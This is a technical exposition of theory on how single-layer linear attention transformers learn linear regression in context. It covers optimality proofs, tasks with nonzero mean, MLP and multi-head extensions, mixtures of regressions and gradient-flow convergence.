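The matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the best preconditioner among layers whose weights $p$ and $r$ are zero. Nothing in the training loss forces them to be zero, and when they are not, the prediction is $\hat y = x_q^\top Ag + h$, where $A = uU^\top + rp^\top$ and $h$ collects the two extra terms:

$$h = p^\top\Big(\hat\Lambda+\tfrac1N x_qx_q^\top\Big)Ux_q + u\,s\;r^\top x_q .$$

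These terms depend on information about the prompt. The sample covariance $\hat\Lambda$ shows which directions the examples cover, and the mean squared label $s$ tends to be larger when the task vector is longer. Ridge regression makes good use of $\hat\Lambda$, but Ahn and colleagues and Mahankali and colleagues proved by different routes that the layer should do without it. Both proofs depend on a symmetry of the tasks: a task vector $w$ is as likely as its opposite $-w$.

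### Flipping the sign of the task

The symmetry alone gives a short proof. Replace $w$ by $-w$ and leave the inputs as they are. Every label changes sign, and so do $g$ and the correct answer $w^\top x_q$. But $\hat\Lambda$, $x_q$ and $s$ stay the same, so $h$ does too. Let $e = x_q^\top Ag - w^\top x_q$ be the error of the gradient step alone. The layer's squared error is $(h+e)^2$ for the task $w$ and $(h-e)^2$ for the task $-w$, and the average of the two is $e^2+h^2$. Over all prompts,

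$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y - w^\top x_q)^2\big] = \mathcal E(A) + \mathbb E[h^2].$$

The error of any layer is therefore the error of a preconditioned step plus a nonnegative penalty. Since $\mathcal E(A)$ is at least $\mathcal E(\Gamma^{-1})$, no weights have lower error than those with $p=r=0$ and $uU^\top=\Gamma^{-1}$.

The layer can use the mean squared label only by adding a multiple of $s\,r^\top x_q$ to its prediction, and this term has the wrong sign half of the time. Using the mean squared label as a multiplier could help, for instance by shortening the step when the labels look like mostly noise, but the layer cannot do this.

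For noiseless labels, this argument requires only that the first and third moments of $w$ vanish, because the error $e$ is linear in $w$ and $h$ contains only terms of degree zero and two. If the labels are noisy, the noise must also have a symmetric distribution. The inputs need not be Gaussian, and the query may resemble the examples. The distribution of the inputs and query affects which $A$ is best, but not whether $p$ and $r$ should be zero. If the average task is not zero, $e$ and $h$ can be correlated and the argument fails.

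The weights are optimal only if the penalty is zero, which requires $h=0$ on almost every prompt. Since $s$ varies with $w$ while the rest of $h$ does not, the two terms of $h$ must each be zero. If $u\neq0$, then $r=0$, so $uU^\top=\Gamma^{-1}$. This makes $U$ invertible, so $p=0$. If $u=0$, then $A=rp^\top$ has rank one and can equal $\Gamma^{-1}$ only in one dimension. So in two or more dimensions the optimum is unique, apart from rescaling $u$ against $U$ and changing weights that never affect the prediction. In one dimension there is another solution, with $u=U=0$ and $rp=\Gamma^{-1}$. It scores each example by its label and averages the inputs, instead of scoring by the input and averaging the labels, but both give the same product $y_ix_i$.

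### One convex problem per coordinate

Ahn and colleagues take a longer route, which deals with the non-convexity of the loss directly. They leave the query token out of the attention sum, so the matrix in the middle of the prediction is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}\hat\Lambda & g\\ g^\top & s\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $b=(p,u)$ be the last row of $W^{PV}$, and let $c_1,\dots,c_d$ be the first $d$ columns of $W^{KQ}$, so that $c_j$ is the $j$-th column of $U$ with the $j$-th entry of $r$ underneath. The layer then multiplies the $j$-th coordinate of the query by $b^\top Gc_j$.

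Suppose first that $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_j$. The query is independent of the examples and its coordinates are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error splits into a sum,

$$\sum_{j=1}^d \lambda_j\,\mathbb E\big[(b^\top Gc_j - w_j)^2\big].$$

The summands all contain the same vector $b$, so we cannot minimise them one at a time. Each is also non-convex because it depends on the product of $b$ and $c_j$.

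The next step removes both difficulties. The number $b^\top Gc_j$ equals $\langle G, bc_j^\top\rangle$, where the brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". Replace the rank-one matrix $bc_j^\top$ by an arbitrary $(d+1)\times(d+1)$ matrix $X$ and consider

$$f_j(X) = \mathbb E\big[(\langle G,X\rangle - w_j)^2\big].$$

The expression inside the square is linear in $X$, so $f_j$ is convex and any point where its gradient vanishes is a global minimum. Minimising over all matrices $X$, rather than only those of the form $bc_j^\top$, cannot raise the minimum. So if each $f_j$ has a minimiser of the form $bc_j^\top$, with the same $b$ for every $j$, those weights are optimal for the layer.

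The candidate is $X_j = E_{d+1,j}/\gamma_j$. Here $E_{d+1,j}$ has a 1 in row $d+1$ and column $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\gamma_j$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $\Gamma$. The gradient of $f_j$ is

$$2\,\mathbb E\big[\langle G,X\rangle G\big]-2\,\mathbb E[w_jG].$$

Because $\langle G,E_{d+1,j}\rangle$ is $g_j$, the $j$-th entry of $g$, checking the candidate requires only the averages of $w_jG$ and $g_jG$, block by block.

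| Block of $G$ | Average after multiplying by $w_j$ | Average after multiplying by $g_j$ | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat\Lambda$ | 0 | 0 | The product is linear in $w$, and $w$ has mean zero |
| $s$ | 0 | 0 | The product is cubic in $w$, and $w$ is as likely as $-w$ |
| $g$ | $\lambda_j e_j$ | $\lambda_j\gamma_j e_j$ | Second moments of $w$; second and fourth moments of Gaussian inputs |

Here $e_j$ is the $j$-th coordinate vector. Both averages are multiples of the same matrix, $E_{d+1,j}+E_{j,d+1}$, with factors $\lambda_j$ and $\lambda_j\gamma_j$. Dividing the second by $\gamma_j$ makes them equal, so the gradient vanishes at $X_j$.

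Setting $b=e_{d+1}$ and $c_j=e_j/\gamma_j$ recovers the weights, since $bc_j^\top=X_j$ then holds for every $j$ at once. In the original notation, these weights are $u=1$, $p=r=0$ and $U=\Gamma^{-1}$. If the covariance is not diagonal, Ahn and colleagues rotate the inputs into the eigenvector basis of $\Lambda$. The rotated task vector still has the distribution $N(0,I)$, so the diagonal case applies.

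The proof works because the $d$ separate minimisers $X_j$ all have the form $bc_j^\top$ with the same $b$, so a single setting of the weights can produce all of them. The symmetry of the tasks puts zeros in the $\hat\Lambda$ and $s$ rows of the table, and without those zeros the best $X_j$ would generally not have this form.

At one point, the written proof incorrectly describes $X_j$ as the unique minimum of $f_j$. Since $G$ is symmetric, $X_j$, its transpose, and any weighted average of the two give the same prediction. The error does not affect the theorem, which states only that the weights are optimal. The transposed matrices would require a different $b$ for each coordinate, so the layer cannot implement them in two or more dimensions.

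Both papers assume a single attention head, and Mahankali and colleagues leave multiple heads to future work. Extra heads cannot lower the minimum of this loss when the tasks are symmetric. The predictions of several heads add up, so they replace $bc_j^\top$ with a sum of such matrices, and $X_j$, which solves the enlarged problem, is already optimal among all matrices. Extra heads can still change how training proceeds, as they did for von Oswald and colleagues.

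### The distance to ridge regression

Mahankali and colleagues start from the ideal predictor and ask how close the layer can come to it. In their main theorem, the inputs and the task vector are both $N(0,I)$, the labels have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the sum again excludes the query token. For a given prompt, the layer's prediction is $v^\top x_q$ with coefficient vector $v=C^\top Gb$, where $C$ has columns $c_1,\dots,c_d$.

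With $X$ again the matrix of inputs and $\vec y$ the list of labels, the ridge regression estimate is

$$\hat w = (X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top\vec y .$$

As the conditional mean of $w$, it gives the smallest expected squared error of any predictor. Any other predictor's error is the error of ridge regression plus the squared difference between the two predictions. Because the query is independent of the examples and has identity covariance, averaging over it leaves

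$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-y_q)^2\big] = C_0 + \mathbb E\|v-\hat w\|^2,$$

where $y_q$ is the query's label and $C_0$ does not depend on the weights.

Lowering the loss thus means approximating ridge regression. The central step of the proof replaces $\hat w$, which the layer cannot compute, by something within its reach. For a suitable number $\eta$ and *every* setting of the weights,

$$\mathbb E\|v-\hat w\|^2 = C_1 + \mathbb E\|v-\eta X^\top\vec y\,\|^2 ,$$

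with $C_1$ another constant. Since $\eta X^\top\vec y$ is one gradient step from zero on the summed squared error, the theorem follows at once.

To prove the identity, Mahankali and colleagues show that the two expectations have the same gradient at every point. Two functions with equal gradients everywhere differ by a constant. With respect to $b$, the gradients are

$$2\,\mathbb E\big[GC(v-\hat w)\big]\quad\text{and}\quad 2\,\mathbb E\big[GC(v-\eta X^\top\vec y\,)\big].$$

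They agree if $\mathbb E[GC\delta]=0$, where $\delta=\hat w-\eta X^\top\vec y$ is the part of the ridge estimate that the gradient step misses. Writing out the blocks,

$$GC\delta = \begin{pmatrix}\hat\Lambda U\delta + g\,r^\top\delta\\ g^\top U\delta + s\,r^\top\delta\end{pmatrix}.$$

Half of the terms average to zero by sign symmetry. Given the inputs, the task and the noise are as likely as their negatives, so any product of an odd number of labels averages to zero. Both parts of $\delta$ are linear in the labels, $\hat\Lambda$ contains no labels, and $s$ contains their squares, so $\hat\Lambda U\delta$ and $s\,r^\top\delta$ average to zero. The remaining terms contain $g$ multiplied by $\delta$, and they vanish for all $U$ and $r$ if $\mathbb E[g\delta^\top]=0$. The gradient with respect to $C$ leads to the same condition.

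Rotation invariance supplies it. Rotate all the inputs and the task vector by the same matrix $R$. The labels do not change, while $X^\top\vec y$ and $\hat w$ both rotate by $R$. The Gaussian distributions do not change either, so the matrix $M=\mathbb E[X^\top\vec y\,\hat w^\top]$ satisfies $M=RMR^\top$ for every rotation and reflection. Only multiples of the identity do that. The matrix $\mathbb E[X^\top\vec y\,\vec y^\top X]$ is a multiple of the identity for the same reason, and a single number is enough to match the two. Comparing their traces gives

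$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb E[\hat w^\top X^\top\vec y\,]}{\mathbb E[\vec y^\top XX^\top\vec y\,]} .$$

This is the coefficient from regressing the ridge estimate on $X^\top\vec y$ across prompts. It equals $1/(N+d+1+\sigma^2)$, the isotropic case of the value found earlier.

The constant $C_1$ is the extra error from taking one fixed gradient step instead of solving the regression. Without noise and with at least $d$ examples, the solver recovers $w$ exactly, so $C_0$ is zero and $C_1$ is $\frac{d(d+1)}{N+d+1}$. For two dimensions and ten examples, $C_1$ is about 0.46, compared with an error of 2 for always predicting zero.

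Sign symmetry makes the extra weights useless, and rotation invariance reduces the preconditioner to a single number. If the inputs have unequal variances and $w$ is still $N(0,I)$, rotation invariance is lost, but the proof still works if we replace $\eta X^\top\vec y$ by $Ag$, with $A=\mathbb E[\hat wg^\top]\,\mathbb E[gg^\top]^{-1}$. The remainder $\hat w-Ag$ is again uncorrelated with $g$, the other steps hold with distances weighted by $\Lambda$, and $A=\Gamma^{-1}$ when there is no noise. If $w$ is instead drawn from $N(0,\Lambda^{-1})$, as Mahankali and colleagues assume, the earlier change of coordinates restores rotation invariance, and their first theorem applies directly.

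### A minimiser and every minimiser

Ahn and colleagues state that a particular setting of the weights is a global minimiser, up to rescaling. This alone does not rule out other weights that have the same average error but predict by a different method, and training might find those instead. Mahankali and colleagues state that every global minimiser outputs the gradient-step prediction. They add in a later version of their paper that the optimal weights are not unique, although the predictor is.

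The difference is in how the papers word their theorems, since the convex functions $f_j$ also give uniqueness. If two optimal settings made different predictions on a set of prompts with positive probability, the midpoint of their matrices $X$ would predict the average of their predictions. Because squaring is strictly convex, the midpoint's error would then be below the minimum, which is impossible.

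The identity in the second proof holds for all weights, so a layer whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum has a coefficient vector within mean squared distance $\epsilon$ of the gradient step. This is useful because actual training stops a little short of the minimum. The bound is an average over the training distribution, though, so the deviation can still be large on rare prompts.

Neither argument extends easily to deeper networks, because their predictions contain products of many weight matrices. Ahn and colleagues prove a weaker result for three or more layers, with a fixed pattern of zeros in the weights and tasks drawn from $N(0,\Lambda^{-1})$. They show that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small among the settings in which every layer's preconditioner is a multiple of $\Lambda^{-1}$. A point with a small gradient need not be a minimum, and the gradient may not reach exactly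 zero at any setting of this form.

### When the training targets are not linear

Mahankali and colleagues also analyze the layer when it is trained on tasks other than linear regression. The labels are $y_i=f(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where each prompt has its own random function $f$. They assume that rotating the input before applying $f$ leaves the distribution of functions unchanged, and that $f$ is as likely as $-f$. The inputs are still drawn from $N(0,I)$.

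Random neural networks of any depth and width qualify if their first and last layers have independent Gaussian weights. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a rotation doesn't change their distribution, and neither does changing the sign of the last layer's weights.

The conclusion is almost unchanged. Every global minimiser still predicts $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i^\top x_q$, one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, even though no linear function generated the labels. The proof repeats the earlier one with $\hat w$ replaced by $\bar u$, the coefficient vector of the best linear prediction of the query's label given the examples, and

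$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb E[\bar u^\top X^\top\vec y\,]}{\mathbb E[\vec y^\top XX^\top\vec y\,]}.$$

The two requirements on $f$ supply the sign symmetry and the rotation invariance.

It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that gradient descent on a linear model is a good way to learn neural networks. For any given prompt, this layer's prediction is a linear function of the query, whatever its weights. The only part of $f$ that it can capture is the best linear approximation, with coefficient vector $m_f=\mathbb E_x[f(x)x]$. Mahankali and colleagues offer the same explanation, that the architecture probably prevents the layer from exploiting more complex structure in the labels. The rest of $f$ acts much like label noise and shortens the step. In terms of $m_f$, the step size is

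$$\eta = \frac{\mathbb E\|m_f\|^2}{(N-1)\,\mathbb E\|m_f\|^2+\mathbb E[y^2\|x\|^2]} .$$

Take a random two-layer network with ReLU units (each outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise), standard Gaussian weights and no label noise. Each ReLU is half a linear function and half an absolute value, and only the linear half contributes to $m_f$. The formula gives $\eta=1/(N+2d+3)$ for any width, smaller than the $1/(N+d+1)$ for linear tasks. The layer's error, as a fraction of the mean squared label, is

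$$1-\frac12\cdot\frac{N}{N+2d+3}.$$

With ten dimensions and ten examples, that is about 0.85, and no number of examples brings it below one half. A more extreme case is a random quadratic form $f(x)=x^\top Qx$, where the entries of $Q$ are independent, zero-mean Gaussians. It meets both requirements, but $m_f=0$, so the optimal step size is zero and the best layer predicts zero for every query.

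Mahankali and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the labels affects the learned algorithm less than the distribution of the inputs does. This holds only within the families of tasks that their assumptions allow. Linear tasks whose coefficients have unequal variances violate rotation invariance, and for those the best preconditioner depends on the task covariance as well as the input covariance. The nonlinear theorem is better read as a statement about the layer, which has one term that is odd in the labels, $x_q^\top Ag$. If the training problem has no preferred direction, $A$ must be a multiple of the identity.

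### A global minimum need not be where training ends

These theorems compare the loss at different weights and do not describe the path gradient descent takes during training. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) draws the same distinction between Ahn and colleagues' theorem and Zhang and colleagues' convergence result.

The distinction matters here because the loss has many points where gradient flow stops. The origin is one, and in two or more dimensions there are also unbounded families of them. If $u$, $p$ and $r$ are zero, the gradient vanishes whenever $\operatorname{tr}(U\Lambda^2)=0$, however large $U$ is. With $\Lambda=I$, for example, $U=\mathrm{diag}(1,-1)$ satisfies this condition. The layer predicts zero at all these points, and small changes to the weights can lower the loss, so the points are saddles.

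The loss can even have a local minimum that is not global. In the earlier case with input variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, one such minimum has $u$ and $U$ equal to zero, $p=(1,0)$ and $r=(0.204,0)$, so that $A=\mathrm{diag}(0.204,0)$. This is the best rank-one step. It ignores the weak coordinate and has an error of 1.73, compared with 1.11 at the global minimum.

An improvement would have to come from the weak coordinate, with $u$ and the corresponding diagonal entry $t$ of $U$ both moving away from zero. But because $p$ and $r$ are nonzero, any such move also makes $h$ nonzero. With the query token left out of the sum and the other entries of $U$ chosen as favourably as possible, a small move changes the error by approximately

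$$7.1\,u^2-2ut+0.4\,t^2 .$$

This expression is positive unless $u$ and $t$ are both zero. Small changes to the remaining weights do not lower the error either, so gradient flow that starts close enough to this point stays near it and never reaches $\Gamma^{-1}$. With longer prompts, the corresponding point is a saddle. For 100 examples, the coefficients of $u^2$ and $t^2$ there are about 8.3 and 0.04, and the expression is negative for $t=20u$.

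If $p$ and $r$ start at exactly zero, gradient flow cannot reach this local minimum. Both $rp^\top$ and $h^2$ are at least quadratic in $p$ and $r$, so the gradients with respect to $p$ and $r$ are zero and both stay at zero.

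## Training tasks whose average is not zero

The optimality proofs rely on a task $w$ being as likely as $-w$. This symmetry fails when the average training task is not zero. For example, if each prompt contains house prices from a different city, the coefficient on floor area is positive on average, because a larger floor area raises the price in nearly every city. We can model such tasks by drawing $w$ from $N(\mu,\Sigma_w)$ with a nonzero mean $\mu$. A good predictor would start from $\mu$ and use the examples to correct it, but a single linear attention layer cannot do this.

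The literature on this case calls the starting vector of the in-context step its "initialisation". This vector holds coefficients used inside the trained layer's computation and is different from the weights from which training starts.

### A prior guess has to pass through the examples

As in Ahn and colleagues' version of the layer, leave the query token out of the attention sum. Take noiseless labels and set $r$, the lower-left block of the key-query matrix, to zero. Since $g=\hat\Lambda w$, the prediction becomes

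$$\hat y = x_q^\top U^\top\hat\Lambda\,(u\,w+p).$$

Compare this with one preconditioned gradient step from $\mu$. The gradient of the prompt's squared error at $\mu$ is $\hat\Lambda(\mu-w)$, so the step predicts

$$x_q^\top\mu + x_q^\top A\hat\Lambda(w-\mu).$$

The layer can produce the second term exactly, with $U^\top=A$, $u=1$ and $p=-\mu$, but it cannot add the first. The only part of its output that does not depend on the labels is $x_q^\top U^\top\hat\Lambda p$, so the sample covariance, which changes from prompt to prompt, multiplies any guess stored in $p$. With fewer examples than dimensions, the part of $p$ orthogonal to all the example inputs has no effect on the output.

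Starting from zero instead of $\mu$ can greatly increase the error. Suppose there are $d=10$ dimensions and $N=10$ noiseless examples, with $\Lambda=\Sigma_w=I$ and $\mu=(2,\dots,2)$, so that $\|\mu\|^2=40$. The best gradient step from $\mu$ has an expected squared error of $\frac{d(d+1)}{N+d+1}\approx5.2$, the same as for tasks with mean zero. The best preconditioned step from zero has an error of 15.0, and the best choice of $p$ lowers this only to 14.9. Always predicting $\mu^\top x_q$, without using the examples, gives an error of 10, which is lower than both errors from zero.

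The best preconditioner for the step from zero, given by the earlier general formula with $\Sigma_w+\mu\mu^\top$ in place of $\Sigma_w$, shows where the error comes from. In this example its multiplier is about 0.82 along $\mu$ and 0.16 in the other nine directions, compared with 0.48 in every direction for the step from $\mu$. The labels vary mostly because of the shared component, and random variation in $\hat\Lambda$ spreads that component into the other directions as noise. The small multiplier in those directions suppresses this noise, along with most of what distinguishes one task from another.

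### The error that attention alone cannot avoid

These figures assume $r=0$, which need not be optimal once the symmetry is gone. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, prove a bound for all settings of the layer's weights. They assume Gaussian inputs, Gaussian tasks with any mean and covariance, and Gaussian label noise. Compared with the best gradient step that starts from $\mu$, the extra error of any single-head linear attention layer is at least

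$$\frac{2}{3(N+1)}\,\mu^\top\Lambda\mu .$$

The factor $\mu^\top\Lambda\mu$ is the shared component's contribution to the mean squared label. In the ten-dimensional example, the bound is 2.4, so every such layer has an error of at least about 7.7.

The extra error shrinks as prompts get longer, and Zhang, Wu and Bartlett note that the $1/N$ rate cannot be improved. With many examples, a preconditioned step from zero recovers $w$, so a good starting point makes little difference. The bound therefore matters mainly for short prompts and large means.

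Their theorem also states a second lower bound,

$$\frac{(\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma_w)+\sigma^2)^2}{(N+1)^2\operatorname{tr}((\Lambda\Sigma_w)^2)}\,\mu^\top\Lambda\mu ,$$

and claims that the larger of the two holds. That cannot be right in general. The second bound grows without limit as the noise variance $\sigma^2$ increases, while the true gap never exceeds $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma_w)+\mu^\top\Lambda\mu$, because the layer can always predict zero. The proof establishes the second bound only where it is the smaller of the two, so the first is the one to rely on.

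### How a linear MLP supplies the missing term

In a full transformer, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) follows each attention layer and processes every token separately. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett add an MLP without the usual nonlinearity, so it only multiplies each token by a matrix. They call the combination a linear transformer block.

This is enough because the skip connection adds $E$ to the attention layer's output. Without the MLP, the skip connection does not change the prediction, since the query's label slot holds a zero. But the MLP can also use the entries above that slot, which contain $x_q$. If the last row of the MLP's matrix starts with $\gamma^\top$, the block's prediction is $\gamma^\top x_q$ plus an attention term of the same form as before.

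This extra term reduces the problem to the mean-zero case. Subtracting $\mu^\top x_i$ from each label is a linear operation on the token $(x_i,y_i)$, so the attention weights can absorb it. The new labels come from the task $w-\mu$, which has mean zero, so the sign-flip argument applies to the attention term. The offset $\gamma^\top x_q$ then only has to add back $\mu^\top x_q$, which attention alone cannot do.

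Zhang, Wu and Bartlett write GD-β for the class of predictors

$$\beta^\top x_q + x_q^\top A\,(g-\hat\Lambda\beta),$$

which take one preconditioned step from a learned starting point $\beta$. Every such predictor can be written as a linear transformer block. Conversely, if at least two directions of the task vector both vary and affect the labels, every optimal block computes the same function, which is the GD-β predictor with $\beta=\mu$ and the preconditioner already derived for mean-zero tasks with noisy labels, where $\Sigma_w$ is now the covariance around $\mu$. The error of the best block does not depend on $\mu$ at all.

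The ideal predictor for these tasks is ridge regression that shrinks towards $\mu$ instead of zero. Excluding the noise in the query's label, the best block's error is within a constant factor of the ideal predictor's if $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma_w)$ is at most a constant multiple of $\sigma^2$. Both errors are then of order $\sum_i\min(\sigma^2/N,\phi_i)$, where the $\phi_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Lambda^{1/2}\Sigma_w\Lambda^{1/2}$. The condition on the noise is necessary. In the noiseless example, ten examples determine $w$ exactly, so the ideal error is zero, but the block's is still 5.2.

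Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also trained a six-layer version of GPT-2, a standard transformer with softmax attention, with and without its MLPs. The tasks had 20 dimensions, 40 noiseless examples and identity covariances.

| Mean of the task vectors | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,\dots,0)$ | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| $(10,\dots,10)$ | 0.013 | 8.871 |

Removing the MLPs raised the loss by a factor of 8 for mean-zero tasks and almost 700 for the shifted ones. The theorem does not cover this network, which has many layers and a softmax, but the difference between the two factors suggests that the MLPs help with the shared component in particular, not only by making the network larger.

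### Training the starting point

Knowing the best $\beta$ does not guarantee that training finds it. The GD-β loss is not convex, since $A$ multiplies $\beta$, but it has a convenient form. In the noiseless case the estimated coefficient vector misses $w$ by $(I-A\hat\Lambda)(\beta-w)$. Averaging over tasks gives

$$(\beta-\mu)^\top H_A(\beta-\mu) + F(A),\qquad H_A=\mathbb E\big[(I-A\hat\Lambda)^\top\Lambda(I-A\hat\Lambda)\big],$$

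where $F(A)$ is the error of a step that starts from $\mu$. Label noise adds a term to $F$ and leaves the rest unchanged.

Zhang, Wu and Bartlett prove that if $\Lambda$ is invertible, gradient flow on this loss converges to $\beta=\mu$ and the best $A$ from every initial pair $(\beta,A)$. If the inputs never vary in some direction, the parts of $\beta$ and $A$ that don't affect predictions stay at their initial values. The proof first shows that $\beta$ approaches $\mu$. For any fixed $A$, the loss is a strongly convex quadratic in $\beta$ with its minimum at $\mu$. The convexity is strong because $\hat\Lambda$ varies between prompts, so no single $A$ can make $I-A\hat\Lambda$ vanish on all of them. Once $\beta$ is close to $\mu$, the remaining problem is nearly the convex one of choosing $A$.

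For $\Lambda=I$ a rate for the first stage follows directly. For a unit vector $a$,

$$a^\top H_A a \;\ge\; 1-2\|Aa\|+\Big(1+\frac2N\Big)\|Aa\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{2}{N+2},$$

so under gradient flow on the expected squared error, the distance from $\beta$ to $\mu$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-4t/(N+2)}$. The guarantee is weaker for longer prompts, where the examples can correct a poor start and the loss penalises it less.

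This convergence theorem treats $\beta$ and $A$ as the trainable parameters. The weights of a real block enter through products of several matrices, and Zhang, Wu and Bartlett leave training those weights as an open problem.

### More heads, or a guess in the query's label slot

With more heads, attention might not need an MLP. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, prove that using more than $d+1$ heads does not lower the minimum achievable loss. In the notation of Ahn and colleagues' proof, each head adds one rank-one matrix to $X_j$, the matrix whose inner product with $G$ multiplies the $j$-th query coordinate. With $d+1$ heads, each head can supply one row of every $X_j$, so the $X_j$ can already be any matrices.

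For mean-zero tasks the extra heads cannot lower the minimum, but here they can. With enough heads, the layer can compute the trace of $\hat\Lambda$, which is the average squared length of the example inputs. For $\Lambda=I$ this is close to $d$ on every prompt, so a multiple of $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Lambda)\,\mu^\top x_q$ is a good substitute for the missing offset. For noiseless tasks with $\Lambda=\Sigma_w=I$ it is also the best substitute that can be formed from $G$, and the error above that of the best step from $\mu$ is exactly

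$$\frac{2\|\mu\|^2}{Nd+2}.$$

In the ten-dimensional example this is 0.8, which brings the total to about 6.0. That is below 7.7, the lower bound for any single-head layer, but still above 5.2.

Xie and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They used the same ten dimensions, ten examples and mean $(2,\dots,2)$, and trained with Adam for 5,000 steps on batches of 2,048 tasks. The final loss fell as they added heads up to 11, then levelled off above the loss of one gradient step from $\mu$. When they varied the mean with 11 heads, the gap between these two losses grew roughly in proportion to $\|\mu\|^2$, as the formula predicts.

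However, their theorem about infinitely long prompts is wrong. It states that when $\mu\neq0$, the loss of a multi-head layer has no nontrivial stationary point in this limit. But as $N$ grows, $\hat\Lambda$ tends to the identity, and a plain gradient step of size 1 from zero recovers $w$ exactly. The loss there is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero too. The proof mistakenly treats two examples from one prompt as independent, although they share a task vector. The gap exists for finite prompts but vanishes as they get longer.

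Xie and colleagues replace the zero in the query's label slot with a trainable guess $v^\top x_q$ to close the gap without an MLP. The skip connection carries the guess into the prediction, and attention adds a correction. In their experiments, a single head with this change matched the loss of a gradient step from the prior mean for each mean they tried, and its predictions were close to those of the step. When they instead put a fixed wrong guess in the slot for tasks with mean zero, the loss stayed above that of gradient descent even with 11 heads, by an amount proportional to the square of the guess's error.

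Xie and colleagues contrast this design with the linear transformer block, whose optimum they describe as a Newton step rather than a gradient step. The two architectures can represent the same functions, since both add a free linear function of $x_q$ to the same attention term. Their optima therefore coincide, and when both covariances are the identity, the best preconditioner is just a step size. In two or more dimensions, the uniqueness theorem for the block also proves their conjecture that no setting of the modified layer does better than the best single gradient step from $\mu$. The advantage of the trainable guess is that it needs only $d$ extra parameters.

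They tried a similar idea on two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which scored how similar two sentences were after seeing ten labelled examples. Adding a guess from a small separate model to every example and to the query lowered the squared error for both. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because the guesses also gave the language models new information about the answers.

### Mixtures of regressions

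The coefficient vector can also vary within a prompt. Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, study prompts in which each example uses one of $K$ hidden vectors, chosen at random and not identified in the prompt. The query's vector is also unknown, so the best linear prediction for a given mixture uses the weighted average $m=\sum_k\pi_k\beta_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th vector $\beta_k$.

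Jin and colleagues construct a deep transformer, with ReLU in its attention layers, that fits the hidden vectors by expectation-maximisation. This algorithm alternates between estimating which vector produced each example and refitting the vectors. When the number of vectors is fixed and they are far apart relative to the noise, the transformer's prediction is within about $\sqrt{d/N}$ of $m^\top x_q$, up to logarithmic factors. They also state that, for a single linear attention layer trained on mixture tasks, gradient flow from suitable initial weights converges to a global minimum of the population loss.

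What that minimum computes is easy to work out in a symmetric case. Draw the $K$ vectors afresh for each prompt from $N(0,I)$, with equal probabilities, inputs from $N(0,I)$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Reversing all the vectors and the noise reverses every label, so the optimal layer again takes one gradient step from zero. The moment calculation gives its step size as

$$\frac{N}{N-1+K(d+2+\sigma^2)} .$$

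For $K=1$, this is the earlier result. With ten dimensions and ten noiseless examples, going from one vector to two lowers the step size from 0.48 to 0.30, because the differences between the vectors act like label noise. Even with unlimited examples, an error of $d(1-\frac1K)$ remains, because the layer can at best recover $m$ and cannot identify which vector applies to the query.

This calculation holds only if the hidden vectors average to zero across prompts. If they share a nonzero mean $\mu$, the best prediction again contains the fixed term $\mu^\top x_q$, which a single attention layer cannot add without an MLP or a trainable guess.

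## How gradient flow reaches the minimum

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the starting weights belong to a particular family, gradient flow reaches the global minimum without stopping at the loss's saddles or at the local minimum that appears when prompts are short. They reduce the layer to one matrix and one number, use a conserved quantity to show that the two stay the same size, and then show that the excess loss falls exponentially.

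### The theorem and its starting weights

The theorem uses the noiseless tasks and the population loss set out at the beginning, with $\Lambda$ invertible. Training starts from

$$W^{PV}(0)=\sigma\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{KQ}(0)=\sigma\begin{pmatrix}\Theta\Theta^\top&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\sigma>0$ sets the scale of the weights (it is not the label noise, which is zero here). $\Theta$ can be any $d\times d$ matrix with $\|\Theta\Theta^\top\|_F=1$ and $\Theta\Lambda\neq0$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In terms of the blocks that affect the prediction, the start is $u=\sigma$, $U=\sigma\Theta\Theta^\top$ and $p=r=0$.

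Theorem 4.1 of Zhang and colleagues states that if

$$\sigma^2\,\|\Gamma\|_{op}\sqrt d<2,$$

where $\|\Gamma\|_{op}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Gamma$, then gradient flow converges to a global minimum of the population loss, with

$$u\to\|\Gamma^{-1}\|_F^{1/2},\qquad U\to\|\Gamma^{-1}\|_F^{-1/2}\,\Gamma^{-1},$$

while all other blocks stay at zero. For the earlier example with input variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, the condition allows any $\sigma$ below about 0.54.

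| Condition on the start | Its role |
|---|---|
| $p=r=0$ | The prediction is exactly a preconditioned gradient step throughout training |
| $u=\|U\|_F$ | The two factors stay the same size, so the flow can stop only at zero or at a minimum |
| $u>0$ and $U=\sigma\Theta\Theta^\top$ | The first preconditioner is positive semidefinite, so a small step reduces the error |
| $\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|_{op}\sqrt d<2$ | The starting loss is lower than the loss of always predicting zero |
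| $\Theta\Lambda\neq0$ | None if $\Lambda$ is invertible, because $\|\Theta\Theta^\top\|_F=1$ already implies it |

Zhang and colleagues call the initialization random because $\Theta\Theta^\top$ can be $MM^\top/\|MM^\top\|_F$ for a matrix $M$ with independent random entries. It is much less random than ordinary initialization, which draws every weight at random and so would give nonzero $p$ and $r$, a $U$ that is not symmetric, and a $u$ unrelated to the size of $U$. General small starting weights therefore need a separate analysis.

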